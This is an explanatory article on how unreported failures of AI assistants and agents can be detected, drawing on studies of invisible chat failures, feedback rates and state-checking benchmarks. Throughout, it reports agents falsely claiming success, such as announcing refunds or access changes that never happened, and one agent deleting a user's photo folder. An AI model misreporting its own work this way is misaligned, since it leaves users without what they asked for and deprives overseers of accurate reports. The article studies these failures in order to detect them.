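# Detecting that an AI system has failed its user when nobody reports it

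## What it means for a system to detect its own failure

Failure detection, for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, means recognising that something the system said or did has harmed its user or left the user without what they wanted. This is easy when the user reports the failure through a complaint, a correction or a low rating. Often the user reports nothing. They may not know that an answer is wrong, may not check it, or may give up and go elsewhere. The problem of detecting unreported failures is much the same for chat assistants, robots and agents (AI systems that take a series of actions through tools, such as database calls or file edits, to finish a task).

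A customer asks an airline's AI customer-service agent to move a booking to another flight and refund the difference in fare. The agent replies that it has updated the reservation and sent $686 back to the customer's card, but the airline's database holds no record of either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses an exchange like this to introduce false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it is not complete. The environment is whatever the system acts on, such as databases, files, devices or physical objects. If the customer thanks the agent and closes the window, the airline receives no complaint, and the customer finds out at the airport or when the card statement comes.

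The agent, or software running beside it, needed a way to notice the failure. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem clearly. It reviews studies published between 2020 and 2023 on robots and chatbots that apologise, and identifies what a system must be able to do for its apology to be more than a polite phrase. The system must trace the harm to its own behaviour, explain what caused that behaviour, and adapt so that it repairs the damage or does not repeat it. These abilities are enough if the user has already reported the failure. If not, the system must first detect the failure through continuous awareness of itself, the user and the environment they share, an ability the paper numbers zero. The airline agent could probably write a decent apology for a lost refund, but it doesn't know that it needs to.

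Harland and colleagues found very little that would fill position zero. Few technical studies had tried to build any of these abilities. In one that did, some of the same researchers trained an agent to watch the side effects of its actions and learn which of them upset the user, but they used simulated users in a small, fully predictable environment. Other researchers had proposed comparing a system's state with the state it should be in, looking for anomalies, or inferring a loss of trust from users' words and facial movements. Harland and colleagues thought it unclear how far chatbots like ChatGPT had any of the four abilities. These chatbots would readily apologise and retract a statement once a user pointed out a mistake, but they had no function for verifying a particular statement. Harland and colleagues call the difference between what the apologetic wording implies and what the system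 can do a "capability gap". Most of the measurements now available are more recent than the studies they reviewed.

### Failure, error, dissatisfaction and doubt

Harland and colleagues also argue that detecting an offence differs from detecting errors in general, because a system whose components all work correctly can still offend by breaking a social norm or pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's. This distinction applies beyond apologies, so it matters how failure is defined.

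From here on, a failure is an output or action that leaves the user's goal unmet or harms the user, whether or not anyone notices. Robotics researchers often define it differently. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of medical robots' failures and people's reactions to them, separates an error, which is a faulty internal state (the navigation system computes a false position), from a failure, which is a departure from the robot's expected service that the user can observe. That definition fits a robot that bumps into a wall, but it fits the airline case poorly because the customer has nothing to observe until the damage is done. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call such a failure invisible, meaning that something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it.

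Three other things travel with failure often enough that people use them as stand-ins for it.

Failure differs from technical error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, uses "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome, because agents correct some of their errors and go on to finish the task. If an airline agent's first database call times out and its second succeeds, there has been an error but no failure. An agent can also fail without a technical error. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to collect participants' documents. It received the details of two attachments, a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid, but it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant a needless reminder. The agent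 later verified the files it had selected, but this did not expose the omission because the declaration was not among them.

Dissatisfaction is also a poor proxy for failure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four different sets of instructions. On a test of truthfulness in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate almost no matter what. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the four versions, and they rated the accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. The study shows that contradicting users can lead to low ratings, but not that people marked down particular correct answers, because the accuracy scores and the ratings come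 from different conversations. A customer may well leave angry after an agent correctly says that a fare is not refundable, even though the agent has not failed.

An agent can have low confidence in an answer and still be right. For example, an agent that finds two bookings under one name might be only 60% confident that it picked the right one. If its estimates are well calibrated, it will be right in about six out of ten such cases. Potts and Sudhof worry more about the opposite case, which they call the confidence trap, where the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

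The failure in the airline example can occur with no error message, a satisfied customer and an agent that sounds confident. Anyone who monitors only crashes, ratings and hedged answers will count that conversation as a success.

### Which failures a system can see from its own side

Only some failures leave traces inside the system. *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) provides a scheme from robotics that helps to sort them. It classifies what goes wrong between people and robots by who acted, whether the designers meant the actor to act that way, and whether in retrospect the actor should have. The definitions below come from the paper; the airline cases and the judgements in the last column apply its scheme to this example.

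| Failure type | What happens | Airline case | Can the system see it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The system does not do what its makers built it to do | The write to the database crashes | Usually, if something logs the crash |
| Design | The system does what its makers built it to do, but in retrospect it should not | The agent announces a refund on sending the request, without waiting for confirmation | Hardly: every step follows the design |
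| Expectation | The system acts as it should, but the user expected something else | The refund goes out as travel credit, as the fare rules require, and the customer expected money | Only with some model of what the customer expects |
| User | The user acts in a way the system's makers did not intend | The customer types an old booking reference | Partly: a reference that matches no booking stands out, one that matches the wrong booking does not |

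Tolmeijer and colleagues tried the scheme on a real robot, which spent a total of just over a year in a care home as a mobile information point and a helper in therapy sessions, with no technician on site. Its logs recorded system failures well. The robot had to ask for help 1,605 times because it could not get out of a navigation problem, about once every two hours of operation or once every seven interactions with people. It also automatically detected hardware faults and forceful pushes, the latter being deliberate user failures. Pushes and tampering together came to about one in 200 interactions.

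The researchers could not compute the frequency of design and expectation failures from the logs, so they relied on informed guesses. Some of the design failures came to light only through studies with users. In an interview, one participant complained that the robot looked "stupid" because it would start talking to a wall. The robot had misclassified what was in front of it, and its own record of the event presumably looked like any other greeting.

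The general reason for this unevenness is that a system usually needs a definition of a failure to detect it automatically, whether somebody wrote that definition or the system learned it from examples. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some desired property, covers only the properties that somebody wrote into the specification. Anomaly detection needs less, because it looks for any departure from normal behaviour rather than a specific problem. But it can miss a design failure, because the failure can be the normal behaviour. If the airline agent announces every refund too early, no single announcement is anomalous.

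The scheme doesn't fully fit unreported failures, because Tolmeijer and colleagues define failures as actions that cause a loss of trust, and the airline customer leaves with trust intact. Their classification of causes still applies.

### The agent, the customer and the database

The apology review describes awareness of self, user and shared environment. Each gives a detector a source of evidence, and the three sources differ considerably in what they can show about the missing refund.

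The most readily available evidence is the agent's own state and work. This includes its trajectory, which is the full record of one run (messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results), and its self-assessment, which is its own estimate of whether it succeeded. In the simplest version of the booking example, the agent never made the call that changes the booking. The trajectory then contradicts the closing message, so comparing the two can reveal the failure. In a harder version, the agent made the call and received an ordinary acknowledgement, but the change was lost at a later step. That trajectory looks like a success, and the agent has no reason to doubt that it succeeded.

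A misread request is harder still to find in the trajectory. If a customer asks for a flight on the 15th and the agent books one on the 14th, all the calls still succeed. Zhao and colleagues distinguish self-revealing failures, which are visible in the agent's behaviour, from specification-relative ones, which an observer can recognise only by comparing the behaviour with the requirement it violates. The wrong date is specification-relative, so the detector needs the customer's request as well as the booking calls, and it has to interpret that request more accurately than the agent did.

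The customer's behaviour is the second source. Researchers call it implicit feedback when people show satisfaction or dissatisfaction through what they do or say without being asked for a rating. In this case the customer said thank you, which wrongly suggests that the system succeeded. A customer whose refund had gone through would have done the same, so the thanks barely help to tell failure from success. More informative behaviour may come later, such as a second contact or a dispute with the card company, but by then days have passed and another department may hold the evidence. Silence is also common. Potts and Sudhof classed 79% of the failures in their sample of chat transcripts as invisible, and Harland and colleagues cite a study of robots in which one group of people did not react to unexpected behaviour and cared little about the apology.

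Users miss failures partly because they see so little of what the agent did. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play users of different ages and backgrounds who gave tasks to web-browsing agents. In 800 runs where the agent failed an action task, such as sending an email or booking a stay, the simulated users believed the task was done 56% of the time when they saw only the agent's final reply, and 27% of the time once they also saw what had changed on the site. Simulated users are not people, and some of the runs counted as failures were ones the agent had stopped early because the user asked it to. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that users are often satisfied only because they don't know what the agent did.

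That piece of information is the third source, the state of the environment. For the airline it is close to decisive. One query shows that the booking has not changed and that no refund exists, whatever the agent believes and however pleased the customer was. Robots can use the same kind of check. Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, built a robot that judges many of its actions by looking at the world afterwards. When it has picked up a parts caddy, the caddy should no longer be visible on the table, and if it is still there, the pickup has failed. (The inference is weaker in the other direction. A caddy that the robot has knocked to the floor is off the table as well.)

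A state check is only as good as its definition of success. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the automatic checkers that score simulated robots, names the two ways a checker can go wrong. In a phantom success, the checker credits a run that does not fulfil the instruction, for instance because the robot only passed through the accepted state on its way elsewhere. In a silent failure, it denies credit to a run that does fulfil the instruction, but by a route the checker's author did not foresee. Li and colleagues give an example of the second error. A simulated older user, hiring on a freelancing site, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the offer was sent, so the agent stopped before sending it. The checker was written for an offer that had been sent and scored the run as a failure, while the user rated it five out of five.

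Many failures change nothing in the system's environment that a detector could check. If a chat assistant gave a customer a wrong answer about visa rules, no database record would be missing. A detector could compare the answer with a reliable text, if it had one.

### Measuring a detector

Since each source misleads in its own way, any detector built on them will miss some failures and raise some false alarms, and a few standard measures describe how many. Advani's data give realistic numbers. They come from a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and a program checks the final state. Of the runs that count here, 616 were false successes and 8,146 were true ones; runs in which the agent admitted defeat or ended ambiguously stay out. Advani trained a simple text classifier to tell the two apart. Set to flag 10% of runs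 for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. Scaled to 1,000 runs and rounded, that gives:

| | False success | True success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all runs that fail, 70 in 1,000, or 7%. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the detector flags, 50 out of 70, or 71%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real failures, 50 out of 100. Accuracy, the share of all runs the detector sorts correctly, is of little use here because a detector that never flags anything would score 93%, the same as this one.

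Precision depends heavily on the base rate of failure. This detector raises a false alarm on 50 of 930 good runs, about 5.4%. In a service where only 1% of runs fail, the same detector would catch about 7 of the 10 failures in 1,000 runs and raise about 53 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 50% to roughly 12%. Precision measured on a benchmark with many failures is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a service where failures are rare.

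Recall has a different weakness because calculating it requires the number of missed failures, the 20 in the "not flagged" row. On a benchmark, the state checker supplies that number. In a live service, those failures are customers who said thank you and left, and nobody knows how many there are without checking the unflagged cases.

Recall and precision also depend on the threshold, the score a run must reach before the detector flags it as a failure. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against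 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on the base rate of failures, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a bad guide to how many false alarms a reviewer will face.

*Calibration* applies when a system states its confidence as a probability. It is the match between the stated confidence and the actual success rate, so that claims made at 80% turn out right 80% of the time. Thierauf and colleagues describe an earlier robot that, when a person asked how likely it was to manage a dance, answered 0.9. The dance had seven movements, and the robot worked out the answer from its past success rate on each. In their own system the researchers multiply the success probabilities of the steps:

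P(plan) = success(a₁) × success(a₂) × … × success(aₙ)

By that formula, a seven-step plan has a 0.9 probability of success if each step succeeds about 98.5% of the time. Multiplying the steps' probabilities treats the steps as independent, which the researchers concede will sometimes be inaccurate, since an early step may exist to make a later one more likely to work. The stated probability will then differ from the real one. The robot is calibrated if, over many plans to which it gives 0.9, nine in ten succeed.

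A well-calibrated agent can still be bad at detecting its own failures. An agent that reported 93% confidence after each of the 1,000 runs in the table would be perfectly calibrated, because 93% of them succeeded. But it would give the lost refund the same score as every refund that went through, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

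## How many failures users never report

To count the failures that users don't report, somebody other than the user has to decide which conversations went wrong. Potts and Sudhof used language models to assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models found signs of failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these, 12% contained only visible failures, where the user complained, corrected the assistant or showed annoyance. Another 79% contained only invisible failures, and 9% contained both kinds.

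A monitoring system that caught every visible sign would therefore have a recall of at most 21%. Even 21% is a generous estimate of the share of failures users report, because a visible sign need not be a report. In an earlier version of the study, users could count as showing dissatisfaction if their messages merely became curt.

### From signals to a verdict

The annotation has two stages, described in *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up study that reused the procedure. First, three models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI's GPT family, separately read each transcript and list signals of good or bad quality, such as a factual error, a reply that wanders from the request, or a user who asks the same thing again. Claude Opus 4.6 then uses only these lists, not the conversation, to decide whether there was a failure, whether it was visible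 and which pattern it fits. A person can therefore look up the listed evidence behind each verdict, but the second stage cannot find a problem that the first stage missed.

In one of the study's examples, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the assistant answered Baltimore. It then gave a figure of 348 homicides for Baltimore and, when the user asked about Chicago, 492. When the user finally asked which city had the most homicides, the assistant answered Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. The annotating model recorded an unmet goal, a self-contradiction and a wrong claim made without hedging, but no complaint, because the user made none.

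This user may well have noticed the mistake, since asking about Chicago and then repeating the original question looks a lot like checking. "Invisible" describes what a reader of the transcript can see of the user's reaction, and some users in these cases presumably knew the answer was wrong and saw no point in saying so.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. A conversation can fit more than one. Two of the examples below come from the Baltimore conversation, and the rest are invented.

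| Archetype | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The assistant presents something false as settled fact, and the user accepts it | "Baltimore had the most gun murders" |
| Silent mismatch | The assistant answers a different question from the one the user meant, plausibly enough that nobody objects | Someone who wants to avoid crowds asks for the best month to visit Lisbon and gets an answer about the weather |
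| Drift | The replies move away from the request, often by adding material nobody asked for | A request for a 50-word product description ends in a marketing plan |
| Death spiral | The assistant gives much the same answer however often the user asks again | Someone asks three times for a poem without rhymes and gets three rhyming poems |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | "Chicago", three answers after "Baltimore" |
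| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and says nothing | Someone pastes in an error message, gets advice for a different program and writes no more |
| Partial recovery | The assistant repairs part of a failure, and the rest stays broken | A translation omits two paragraphs, and the second attempt restores one |
| Mystery failure | The goal goes unmet, but no other pattern explains why | A wedding speech answers every instruction and is no use to the person giving it |

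In the earlier version, drift and the confidence trap were each more common than all visible failures combined. The silent mismatch was rarer but had the highest share of conversations rated "poor". The walkaway has the weakest evidence of the eight, since it is inferred only from an answer that looks inadequate and a user who didn't reply.

In most of these patterns, the assistant guesses what the user wants. When Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus re-examine about a thousand failures, it found that in 79% of them the assistant had produced fluent text when it could have asked what the user meant. For example, a teacher wanted 75 words of directions for someone running the first meeting of a school's professional learning community. Without asking about the subject or the age group, the assistant wrote a generic list (welcome everyone, do an icebreaker, set guidelines) that exceeded the word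 limit. Nothing in the list was false, so the teacher had no obvious error to object to.

### How far to trust the 63% and the 79%

The overall failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the earlier version, a single Claude model tagged 168,563 conversations, and Potts and Sudhof counted a failure only where the model tagged the user's goal as unmet, which gave a rate of 18%. The two-stage procedure, which gave 63%, counts any conversation that contains a failure indicator, and that can include a slip in an otherwise useful answer. The 18% is closer to the meaning of failure used here, and the 63% is not the share of people who left without what they wanted.

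The share of failures that were invisible was 78% in the first version and 79% in the second. This similarity is only mildly reassuring because both versions draw on the same collection of conversations and use related models to annotate them.

People did not independently verify the labels behind either figure. For the earlier version, each author read 100 transcripts alongside the model's analysis. This is a reasonable way to catch bad labels, but a reader who has already seen a plausible analysis tends to agree with it. Claude Opus re-examined the failures flagged by the first model, confirming 93% and rating another 2% as plausible. This is one Claude model's estimate of another's precision, and it doesn't measure recall because Opus looked only at conversations already flagged. Potts and Sudhof also had GPT-5.2 annotate 2,000 conversations. The overall results were similar, but GPT-5.2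 recorded fewer signals and put many more cases into the mystery category.

A bigger problem for the 79% figure is that about 63% of the conversations end after one user message and one answer. (The failure rate is also about 63%, but this is a coincidence.) The user's only message comes before the answer, so the transcript cannot contain a reaction to it, and any failure is invisible almost by definition. The transcript looks the same whether the user was content or opened a new chat to try again.

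Potts and Sudhof's partial reply is to look at conversations with more than one turn. There, 50% of failures were invisible. The two figures together allow a rough calculation. If every single-turn failure counts as invisible, and *s* is the share of failures that come from single-turn conversations, then

*s* × 100% + (1 − *s*) × 50% = 79%

which gives *s* = 58%. More than half of the failures behind the headline figure thus come from conversations in which the user had no chance to react on the record. For a service that wants to know how often users keep talking and still give no sign of trouble, 50% is the better estimate. For one that wants to know how much its transcripts would reveal, 79% is fair, provided that its users also tend to ask one question and leave.

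The conversations are also old, and the models behind them are far weaker than current ones. Potts and Sudhof first asked Claude Opus whether the problem in each failure would persist with a much more capable model. It answered "definitely" or "probably" for 94% of the failures, nearly always "probably". They later tested this more directly by having newer models answer 2,000 prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is hard to reconcile with Claude Opus's forecast.

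Most of the remaining failures were still annotated as invisible. This label suggests only that the errors were of a kind users tend not to challenge, since the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers and had no chance to object to them.

Some of the newer answers also came from the annotating model's own family, which could have distorted the drop in either direction. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had several language models choose between pairs of answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose answers from their own families 75% to 84% of the time, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 consistently marked down answers from its own family. If the Opus model that Potts and Sudhof used shares that tendency, it may have judged the newer Claude answers too harshly.

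Potts and Sudhof also have a commercial interest in a high invisible share. Both work at Bigspin AI (Potts is also at Stanford), whose *llms.txt* (2026), a description of the company written for AI systems, presents its product as a way to detect failures that standard monitoring misses. However, they have released their code and data, so a sceptic can re-annotate the conversations. A modest sample labelled by people who had not seen the models' labels would resolve much of the uncertainty about the share.

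### Ratings and complaints in live services

Data from working services can show how often users react to answers without anyone having to decide which answers failed. Hong and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, examined 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese assistant. They found 65 clicks on the dislike button (0.16% of sessions) and 199 complaints, compared with 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones, or about 159 repeats for every dislike. People also repeat a question to get a second version of the answer, but the contrast suggests that unhappy users are far more likely to try again than to rate the answer.

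Other figures are higher but still small. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found feedback in 38,992 of roughly a million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4%. Much of that feedback was comments like "wrong" or "try again". These percentages aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators (sessions, users and conversations).

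None of them gives the share of failures that users report, but we can put rough bounds on it for the Chinese assistant. If only 5% of its sessions failed, that would be 2,000 failures, and the 264 dislikes and complaints would cover 13% of them even if each marked a different failure. At the 18% failure rate from the earlier WildChat count, they would cover less than 4%. The users had also opted in to a programme that shares their logs for research and service improvement, so they may have been more willing than most to give feedback.

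*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns against treating the few ratings users give as a sample and scaling them up. People who click the thumbs buttons are a self-selected group, and may do so mainly when an answer was notably good or bad. A user who believes a plausible wrong answer may not rate it, or may give it a thumbs-up.

Users also rarely elaborate on their complaints. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant replied. They attribute this to poorly drafted replies, but whatever the cause, the assistant usually has only one message to learn from.

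### Why users say nothing

Many users don't report an error because they cannot see it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents, counting chatbots as agents. Several kinds limit what people can do about a problem they know about, such as when the agent cannot easily be redirected, a command to stop has no effect, or the damage is permanent. Others keep people from knowing about the problem. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 224, users could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it, and in 38 they could not tell what the agent was doing or had done. An incident can belong to several kinds.

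One of the 152 is an A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. It contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found them only after publication. Readers can't tell a false reference from a real one until they try to find it. In another case, Lovable, a service that builds websites from written instructions, produced an access check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

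Closer involvement by the user did not reliably prevent this. In 114 of the 152 incidents, a person directed the work or took part at each step, and the error was usually in a finished output that looked correct. In the other 38, the agent worked largely on its own and could build further steps on the mistake. Users may also see less of what an agent is doing when it works on its own. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, to tidy a desktop, and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

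Wang and colleagues point out that these counts cannot show how common each breakdown is, because the databases hold only what became public. The bias is especially severe for undetected failures, which are missing from the databases unless somebody later detects them.

Whether a user can see an error also depends on the subject. In the earlier version of their WildChat study, Potts and Sudhof compared the ten most common subject areas and found visible failures strongly over-represented only in software development. Users can easily tell when code doesn't run, and many of the people asking for it know enough to dispute a bad answer. Drift was unusually common in creative writing and interface design. These contrasts are weaker in the raw percentages than in the measure of association that Potts and Sudhof prefer. Still, a low complaint rate in a subject such as general knowledge is poor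 evidence that the answers are better.

The number of invisible failures also depends on the user's skill. In their follow-up study, Potts and Sudhof had a Claude model grade how skilfully people used the assistant in about 21,000 conversations held up to July 2025. The most skilled users attempted harder tasks, which is largely why they had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But only 22% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 86% for the least skilled. The least skilled users therefore had more invisible failures, about 205 per 1,000 conversations, compared with about 140 for the most skilled.

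Part of this result is circular, because the model graded skill from the same transcripts and counted refining a request and questioning an answer as skilled behaviour. Correcting the assistant therefore raises a user's grade and also makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visibility after they controlled for the length of the conversation, the difficulty of the task and the number of skilled behaviours, but this doesn't fully remove the overlap. The practical worry remains, because someone who accepts whatever the assistant says will not report a problem, regardless of their skill grade.

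Some users see that something is wrong and still don't report it. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chat assistants for complex work. Most of the other five, who included school teachers and retired people, did not know that they could give feedback. One said of ChatGPT, "It never asked me to". Better design can change this to some extent. The researchers built an interface with prompts and aids for giving feedback, and the 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

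The experienced users knew that they could object, but often found it hard to say what was wrong. One knew what they wanted but couldn't find wording that got it across to the model, and another struggled to describe where the parts of a chart should go. Some didn't look closely enough to have an objection. One participant checked the overall structure of an answer and called the rest "a gut check", and another, when short of time, pasted the output straight into their work.

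Others didn't think reporting was worth the effort. Several said it was quicker to accept a mediocre reply and fix it by hand, so the conversation ended just as a successful one would. Others started a new chat or took the question to a competing model. One person gave up on a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes, and another stopped giving feedback once the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. But if many users stop giving feedback after repeated basic errors, some of the worst conversations will contain the fewest complaints.

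## Checking the outcome against what the user wanted

A detector can find the missing refund in the airline's database only if it has information about what the records should show. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a page about the company's test environment for agents, begins with another example of an agent falsely reporting success. A support agent tells a traveller that it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking, but the special requests field is still empty.

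ThinkingBox catches this by comparing the booking with a correct version that its makers prepared beforehand. A live service has no prepared answer, so the agent, or a program beside it, has to work out what the correct record would look like. The procedure has six steps:

1. Turn the request into conditions that will be true if the agent meets it.
2. Record the relevant state before acting. Otherwise a refund from last month can pass for the one the customer just asked for.
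3. Act.
4. Read the state back with a separate call that fetches the stored record, and ignore whatever the system replied to the original instruction.
5. Compare the record with each condition.
6. Compare everything else with the earlier snapshot, to find changes that nobody asked for.

The wording of the conditions determines which failures the check can find. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) describes a ThinkingBox run in which a bank employee with read-only access to an internal tool asked for permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it, got an error because the employee already had access to the tool, and then told the employee that it had updated the access. A check for "the employee has access" would have passed, since that was true both before and after the run, so the condition needed to specify write access to catch the failure.

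The conditions should describe the result without prescribing the steps to reach it. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order. An agent that reads the support ticket first, or skips a redundant lookup, fails that test even if it leaves every record correct.

Reviewers inspected every ThinkingBox task and its expected end state by hand, but a live agent that writes its own conditions can misread the request and get both the action and the check wrong. If it takes "the 15th" for "the 14th", it will book the 14th, look for a booking on the 14th and find one. Showing the conditions to the customer before acting would catch some of these mistakes, and so might a second model that sees the request but not the agent's work. ThinkingBox doesn't test either remedy, but Advani's data suggest that an independent check helps, since the rate of false success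 was low where a second party could verify the state.

### The missing refund

Five conditions cover most of what the airline customer asked for, a different flight and a refund of the difference in fare.

| Condition | Before | Read-back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking lists the new flight and no longer lists the old one | Old flight | Old flight | Fails |
| There is exactly one new refund on this booking, equal to the difference in fare | No refund | No refund | Fails |
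| The refund goes to the card that paid for the ticket | No refund | No refund | Fails |
| The passenger's details, bags and other bookings are unchanged | As booked | As booked | Passes |
| The agent's closing message agrees with the records | No message yet | It reports a change and a refund that don't exist | Fails |

The second condition would catch the missing refund even if the agent had changed the flight correctly, in which case a check on the booking alone would pass. It requires exactly one refund because an agent that retries after a timeout can pay twice. The check has to calculate the expected amount from the two fares, since an agent that miscalculates the difference will usually refund the same wrong amount that it announces.

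The fourth condition passes because the agent did nothing. An idle agent satisfies every condition of the form "nothing bad happened", so a useful set of conditions includes at least one that is false before the agent starts.

Even here, a read-back can confirm that the airline has issued the refund, but not that the money has reached the card. That may take days, and the airline would need a later check to find out if the bank had rejected it. Looking for side effects is harder in a live system than in a test. ThinkingBox gives each run its own copy of the database, so any unexpected difference must come from the agent. An airline's database changes constantly as other people book, so a comparison has to be limited to the records that the agent touched.

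### Why a successful tool call proves so little

A tool call succeeds when the receiving system carries out the instruction, even if the instruction was wrong or was only one of several the task needed.

Li, Ko and colleagues measured how often this matters. Their benchmark has 507 tasks for five invented businesses: an online shop, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, with a language model playing the customer or employee. For 12 of the models, they counted how many of the 79,853 failed runs would have been missed by simpler monitors that never read the database. Each monitor's recall is the share of failed runs it would have caught.

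| The monitor accepts a run if | Failures it would catch |
|---|---|
| The agent ended the conversation properly, with no question left open | 15% |
| The agent also made at least one call that changes a record | 19% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 33% |

Even the strictest of these monitors misses two-thirds of the failures. The database comparison found a mismatch in 99% of them, but that figure is nearly circular because the comparison also defined what counted as a failure. The kinds of mismatch are more informative. A field held the wrong value in 78% of failed runs, an expected change was missing in 25%, and there was an unwanted change in 43%, with some runs having more than one kind. A check that only confirmed the requested changes could miss many of the unwanted ones.

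Many of these failures had a warning sign earlier in the trajectory. Li, Ko and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main symptom, and on average 80% contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or a fruitless lookup from which the agent never recovered. However, an alarm on every error would produce many false alarms. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run and still passed 66.5% of its runs, so it presumably recovered from many of those errors.

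The repeated runs also show why a service can't do all its checking before launch. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of its runs, almost as many as Claude Opus 5, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 128 tasks, compared with 241 for Opus. GPT-5.4 failed at least once on most of the tasks it could do.

These figures don't directly measure how many users the agent failed, because many of the conditions come from company policy. One customer of the car insurer asked for more time to pay a $210 bill. Every call succeeded and the customer got the extension, but the run counted as a failure because the customer had already used the two extensions that the rules allow. In another run, a customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent reported the status correctly, and the customer replied "Thanks, that solves it". The run failed because policy required the agent to put the ticket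 on hold while the carrier investigated. A company may want to know about both cases, but the agent didn't fail the first customer and only arguably failed the second. The paper doesn't separate breaches of policy from unmet requests, so anyone who adapts the method should record whose requirement each condition is.

The benchmark can also pass an agent that should fail. For 477 of the 507 tasks, it doesn't check what the agent told the customer, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass.

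### Conditions the user never stated

Requests leave out much that people expect others to work out, so a check based only on the words of the request will miss it. For example, a person who asks for a later flight doesn't say that they also want to keep their suitcase on the booking.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents meet requirements that the user leaves unstated. Each of its 205 scenarios is set on an iPhone and combines a simple request with several unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring the phone. A language model simulated the phone from a written description of its apps and settings. The agent saw the request and the available actions, but it had to query each setting to learn its current value, and it could not ask the user questions. Another model graded each run against conditions that were mostly stated as exact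 values.

In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The run passes if all four of these conditions hold at the end:

- The phone has paired with the colleague's AirPods and connected to them.
- Mono audio is on, because in stereo each listener would hear only one channel.
- The left-right balance is between 0.45 and 0.55. It starts at 0.85, which would leave one listener with a much quieter earbud.
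- The podcast is playing through those AirPods. Switching to mono pauses it, so the agent has to start it again.

The user's request includes only the connection and the purpose. GPT-5 met all four conditions in the run printed in the paper. Across 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio but only 11% also centred the balance.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition in 48.3% of scenarios, although it met 72.7% of the conditions in an average scenario. So in many failures, the model did the obvious part of the task but left out something else. Giving models more time to reason hardly helped. Among the six models tested both ways, the change ranged from a loss of 3.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.5.

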